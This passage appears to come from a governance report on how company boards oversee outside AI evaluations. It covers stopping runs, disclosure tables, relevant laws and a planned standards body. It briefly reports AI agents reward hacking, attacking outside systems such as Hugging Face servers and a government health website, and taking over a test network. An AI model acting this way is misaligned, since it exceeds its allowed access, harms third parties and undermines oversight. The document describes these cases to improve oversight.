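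The conditions also addressed a likely cause. Anthropic trained a model in 80 environments where cheating could earn rewards, and in simulations that model would attack outside systems to succeed at its task. The company's ordinary models didn't misbehave to the same degree. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check before a test that every task has a solution. This check might have removed many of the ExploitGym tasks behind OpenAI's incident.

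But some earlier controls had failed because human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. Anthropic also admitted later that its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehavior this severe, so a board that relied on those audits would have been reassured for months.

### Who should be able to stop a run

Critics can reasonably say that board approval is far too slow for these decisions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took about two days to go from finding the passwords to controlling several groups of its servers. A committee chair who can call a meeting on 24 hours' notice would have spent half that time waiting. Directors also know less than the engineers on duty, and a developer may have to investigate many alerts a week.

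Any on-call engineer should be able to stop a run immediately without permission, so that directors need to spend time only on restarts. The company shouldn't punish anyone for a false alarm raised in good faith. The head of security and the risk officer can jointly restart the run after an ordinary alert. If an agent has reached an outside system or the company has exceeded a tolerance, the run stays off until the committee approves a restart. The chair reviews every such case within two working days.

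This is slower and will sometimes waste money. If a training run costs $2 million a day, a needless stop of six hours costs $500,000, and ten of those a year cost $5 million. Waiting two days for the committee costs $4 million each time, so the committee should reserve this rule for serious cases. But a restart is rarely as urgent as a stop. OpenAI resumed its evaluations within days of the failure on 4 July, and two more days of questions would have been a small loss compared with what followed.

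Staff also have to use their power to stop an evaluation. The engineers on duty on 27 June could apparently have done so but chose not to. OpenAI's 30-minute rule improves on this because staff now need a reason to let a run continue. A tired engineer can still dismiss an alert as a false alarm too quickly, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did.

Internal audit could recheck 20 randomly chosen dismissed alerts each month and send the results to the committee. If one in ten dismissals is wrong, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one mistake.

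## Disclosing findings and reporting them outside the company

After the committee has decided what to do about a finding, it has to decide whom else to tell. Directors can question the evaluator and compare drafts, but customers, regulators and other researchers have only the published report, so it has to describe the conditions of the work as well as the results.

### What an outside reader needs

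To judge a paid evaluation, readers need to know who commissioned it, who paid for it, what the evaluator tested and what it left out. They also need to know what access the evaluator had and for how long, what the developer removed from the report, and what other business the developer and evaluator do together. The report should mention any disagreement within the evaluation team and what management plans to do about the findings.

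Of the 20 published reports that Staufer and colleagues examined, only 3 gave details of how the developer had selected the evaluators, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even those mostly described people hired to do the same tasks as the model for comparison. Seven specified the evaluators' access and resources, and none explained when its findings would stop being valid. Of 21 laws, standards and company policies, only 8 called for disclosure about the integrity of the process, such as how evaluators were selected and paid, and only 2 called for disclosure about access and resources.

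Three proposals would fill different parts of this gap. Staufer and colleagues' Audit Cards template covers the relationship between the evaluator and the developer in the most detail. Its six headings cover who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. STREAM, a reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, covers the test itself in much more detail. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts on it and provide a three-page template with model answers.

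Brundage and colleagues want a standard report that sets out the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, while the public could get a redacted version or a summary.

A committee could use Audit Cards for the first page of a report, STREAM for the technical appendix and the January 2026 proposals for the distribution list. The committee should also include management's response, because readers who learn about a flaw will want to know whether the developer fixed it.

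Suppose Tern, the fictional nonprofit, made 300 attempts to take over a practice network with an AI agent, and one succeeded. Its disclosure could look like this:

| Item | What Tern publishes |
|---|---|
| Commissioning and payment | The board's safety committee chose Tern from three candidates. It paid $400,000 and supplied the computing. Neither depended on the result |
| Scope | Whether a person with ordinary IT skills could use the release candidate of 1 March to take over an administrator's account on a 40-machine network |
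| Left out | Expert attackers, and use by the company's own staff |
| Access and time | Versions with and without safeguards, for 20 working days. The company refused to share the model's written reasoning, so Tern can't say whether the agent recognised the test |
| Result | One takeover in 300 attempts, which used 30 different methods. The company's safety claim failed |
| Redactions | The company requested three. Tern removed two passages that explained the attack and kept the third |
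| Other ties | The developer supplies 13% of Tern's income, including this contract. A donor who provides 20% of Tern's budget owns shares in the developer |
| Dissent | One of four testers thinks the practice network was easier to attack than a real one |
| Company's response | It accepts the finding, has postponed the release and will pay for a retest by 30 April |
| Valid until | The company changes the model, its tools or its safeguards |

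The refusal to share the model's reasoning may be the most useful line, because no reader could have guessed it from the results.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosure can make biased advice worse.

In one experiment, 147 students acted as guessers or advisers. The guessers briefly saw jars of coins from a distance and estimated how much money each held. The advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30, sent the guessers a suggestion. Guessers earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Some of the guessers whose advisers benefited from high guesses learned how their adviser was paid, and the rest didn't.

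| Adviser's incentive | Adviser's average suggestion | Guesser's average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

The guessers became more sceptical after the disclosure and discounted the advisers' suggestions by an extra $2.67. But the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4, so overall the disclosure helped the advisers and hurt the guessers.

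In a second paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers tested two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The researchers also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy.

Later work found conditions in which disclosure helps. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to decline it. Sah (2019) found that disclosure made advice less biased where advisers felt a strong professional duty to put clients first, as in medicine.

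These are laboratory studies, and an AI evaluator, unlike a student with a jar, has a reputation and logs. But people who read that "the developer paid for this evaluation" are in much the same position as the guessers, because they can't tell from that sentence how much to discount the findings. A committee will get more from disclosure if it announces the rule before hiring anyone, so that evaluators have time to end their conflicts. Tern, for example, had already replaced a tester who was discussing a job with the developer, so its disclosure doesn't mention that person. If a government has tested the same model, the committee can also publish that test beside the paid one.

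### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard maths problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, released in November 2024 to measure AI progress. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them; no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch added a note to its paper that day acknowledging OpenAI's support.

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Many readers, and some of the mathematicians who had written the problems, learned this only in January 2025, when a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to it. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had stopped Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

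Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved about 10% of the problems. This doesn't prove cheating, because the public version was a different model, probably used less computing power, and faced an updated set of problems. But readers couldn't judge OpenAI's figure in December 2024, because they didn't know that the company had paid for the test and could see the answers.

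Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access before they take part, and to publish such arrangements itself. It also began preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. When OpenAI paid for a harder set of 50 problems in 2025, Epoch disclosed the funding and kept the solutions to 20 of them to itself.

The late disclosure probably did Epoch more harm than the money itself would have. A safety committee should therefore refuse any contract term that stops the evaluator from naming its client as soon as it signs.

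### What the law requires

Most laws on frontier AI make developers disclose how they manage risks but don't require an outsider to check. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) puts California's 2025 transparency law, New York's amended RAISE Act and parts of the EU's AI Act in this group.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for complying with the AI Act calls for outsiders to evaluate the most capable models before release. A developer can skip this if the model is as safe as one already on the market, or if it has searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. In either case, it must explain why in the report it sends to the European Commission's AI Office before release.

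After release, the developer should also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including some with minimal safeguards, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. It publishes its criteria for selecting evaluators. It may not train on their work without consent or retaliate against those who test in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. That policy should let them publish within 30 business days, unless the risk justifies a longer delay. These terms are better than those many paid evaluators get, because the developer can't hold back an unwelcome finding indefinitely.

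Illinois went further in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). It covers all developers of frontier models, but many of its main duties, including the audits, apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue (FMG's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*). Each of these large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor reports whether the company complied and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The auditor must be competent, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the results (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar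 on Frontier AI*).

As with the White House Accord, each company sets its own standard, so a developer that promises very little in its framework can easily pass the audit.

California chose to regulate auditors first, through two bills its governor signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 lets a state agency designate expert "independent verification organizations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to begin this work, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The digest lists duties for the agency and the verifiers but none for developers, so developers can apparently ignore the new system.

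An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a reason to seek certification. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. This presumption, which lawmakers later removed, would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers.

A draft of SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law, also required annual audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The date was meant to give the new audit industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. ZwillGen notes that developers can redact these disclosures to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The statute requires them to describe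 what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the original for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and doesn't require an audit either. An early draft, published by the New York State Senate, would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but lawmakers have since rewritten the bill. The final law sets up an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which took action against PwC and Promontory over their reports on banks.

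In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that licensed organisations would judge whether a company's framework actually keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. That question is much harder than the one set by Illinois, and more useful. Both writers advocate for the bill, and Freedman runs Fathom, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of the California bill.

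| Law | Independence and payment | Publication and reporting | The board |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Free model access and public selection criteria | Full report to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Receives the results of checks on risk management |
| Illinois SB 315 | No financial interest either way, and no fee that depends on results | The law sets rules for keeping, reporting and publishing audit results | The company's framework must cover internal governance |
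| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State registry and designation, with independence standards | Verifiers report every year to the agency and the legislature | No duty in SB 813's digest |
| New York RAISE Act | No outside audit | The developer's own disclosures | The company describes its own governance |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Licensed organisations outside the developers | Transparency reports | No role in Freedman and Hadfield's account |

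These laws do little to help a safety committee choose the auditor or read the report first, so the committee still needs those rights in its charter.

Australia has announced a stricter approach but hasn't published a draft law. On 10 November 2026 the government said it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, with "significant penalties" for breaches (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). The government's AI Safety Institute would do the assessments (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*), so developers wouldn't choose the evaluator.

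Australia's plan for mandatory AI safeguards followed a late and poorly directed warning from OpenAI. One of the company's models broke into an Australian government health website in June, and the company didn't alert the government until September. It then wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day, The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports. A committee can prevent warnings from going to the wrong place with little effort by keeping a list of named contacts at the main regulators and security agencies, and having someone test it twice a year.

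### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up their own organisation to write common rules. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the three companies have tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

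The AI body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. But FINRA answers to the SEC, which approves its rules, and brokerage firms generally have to join FINRA. The AI body would have no government oversight, and nobody has announced what it could do to a company that breaks its rules. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

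The founders of the AI safety body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch haven't settled whether it would test models itself, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news report. Meta and many developers of open models aren't expected to be in the first round of assessments. Some people in the industry worry that the body could shut competitors out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products (ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026)).

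The founders' list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, and Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's safety committee, though they hadn't yet approached everyone on it. Both have the expertise, but the body they would advise certifies evaluators, and Barnes runs one. It also covers OpenAI, which Christiano helps oversee.

Shared standards could help boards a lot. A committee could compare two developers' results if both used the same test and reported it in the same way, and a small evaluator could refuse bad terms by pointing to a rule. The problem is letting developers certify the people who examine them. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. Until something like that exists, the committee should treat a certificate from a developer-run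 body as one piece of evidence about a candidate and still do its own checks.

### Reporting past the board

A board can receive an accurate report and do nothing. Financial auditors have had a legal way to deal with this since 1995, when Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act.

An auditor that finds signs of an illegal act at a listed company must first tell management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the company's accounts and senior management's failure to fix the problem in time is serious enough that the auditor expects to resign or depart from its standard opinion. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor must give the SEC its own report within one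 more business day, even if it resigns. Investors can't sue the auditor over what it says in the report.

Auditors sent the SEC only about 30 of these reports between 1996 and 2003, according to the Government Accountability Office. The rule may still have worked, because a board that knows the deadline has a strong reason to act before the auditor reports. But those years included the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, so auditors probably missed some cases or kept quiet about them.

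AI evaluators have no equivalent of Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which requires auditors to report illegal acts they find at a client. METR once had no formal permission to alert anyone to its concerns, and state whistleblower protections mainly cover a developer's own employees. Section 10A would also need changes to cover AI evaluators, since releasing a dangerous model may be legal.

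A committee could write a version of this into the contract. If Tern found that a product in use exceeded a risk tolerance, and the committee neither approved a response nor stopped the product within five working days, Tern would report to the full board. The board would then have two working days to act or to inform an agency named in the contract. After that, Tern could send its report directly to the agency, and the company would give up any right to sue over it. Management will worry that an evaluator might overreact to a false alarm, but the seven working days give everyone time to check the logs, and a confidential report to the agency does much less damage than a press release.

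British financial regulators avoid some of this problem because they receive the report regardless of what the firm discloses. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, they can require a "skilled person" to review a firm. The regulator sets the scope and either appoints the reviewer or approves the firm's choice. Either way, the firm pays and must cooperate. If the firm hires the reviewer, its contract must let the reviewer speak to the regulator directly.

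This arrangement would suit AI well because the developer would pay for the review without controlling it, and no new fund would be needed. But the reviewer may still hope for other work from the same industry, and the public may not see the result. In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority ordered a review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The reviewer, Promontory, delivered its report in 2016, but the public could not read all of it until a parliamentary committee published it in February 2018.

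Even without such a law, a board could invite a public body to comment on the scope of the company's next evaluation and promise to send it the full report. The public body might decline, but asking would take little effort.

### Reasons to hold something back

Security is the strongest reason to withhold part of a report. If Tern published the attack that worked, criminals could copy it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department, recommends sharing as much as possible by default but adjusting the detail for three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the results, trusted bodies such as governments can get more sensitive material, and the developer gets the detailed findings it needs to make repairs. Evaluators should keep a large share of their test questions private, but they can describe how they built the questions.

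Developers also have real trade secrets, such as their training methods, but a company can call an embarrassing failure rate a trade secret too. For each proposed redaction, the committee's technical adviser can ask what a rival could build with the information, and reject the redaction if the answer is nothing. If a conclusion depends on a real secret, the evaluator should publish the conclusion and say that some of the supporting evidence has been withheld. The terms OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research allow this.

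Legal privilege usually keeps communications with a lawyer for legal advice confidential, along with many documents that lawyers have prepared for a lawsuit. A company may therefore want its lawyers to hire the evaluator, so that injured customers can't use the report in court, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to give a security firm's report on a data breach to customers who were suing the bank. Its lawyers had directed the work, but the judge found that the bank would have ordered a similar report anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

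Sending every evaluation through the lawyers could make the results harder to publish, since a company that shares a privileged report may lose the privilege. The committee should commission the technical report outside privilege and let the lawyers write a separate memo about what the company might owe. The unprivileged report will sometimes help people who sue the company, but a board that wants outsiders to trust its evaluations has to accept that.

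Finally, people may tell evaluators less if they expect their words to be published. This concern is reasonable, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Since 1976, US aviation has addressed this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. An evaluator can likewise publish that the monitoring system was off for nine days without identifying the engineer who mentioned it.

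Extending that protection to the company would be much riskier, because then nobody outside would learn that the monitoring had failed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act sets a compromise for inspections of audit firms. Inspectors' criticism of a firm's quality controls stays private unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. The firm can therefore be fairly open with the inspectors, but it can't ignore the problem.

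A twelve-month delay is too long for AI, since a developer might release three major models in that time. A committee could allow 90 days before disclosing weaknesses in the company's procedures that haven't harmed anyone. It shouldn't allow any delay in telling customers that a product they already use has exceeded a risk tolerance. Customers can switch off a feature or limit what the agent may do without knowing how the attack works.
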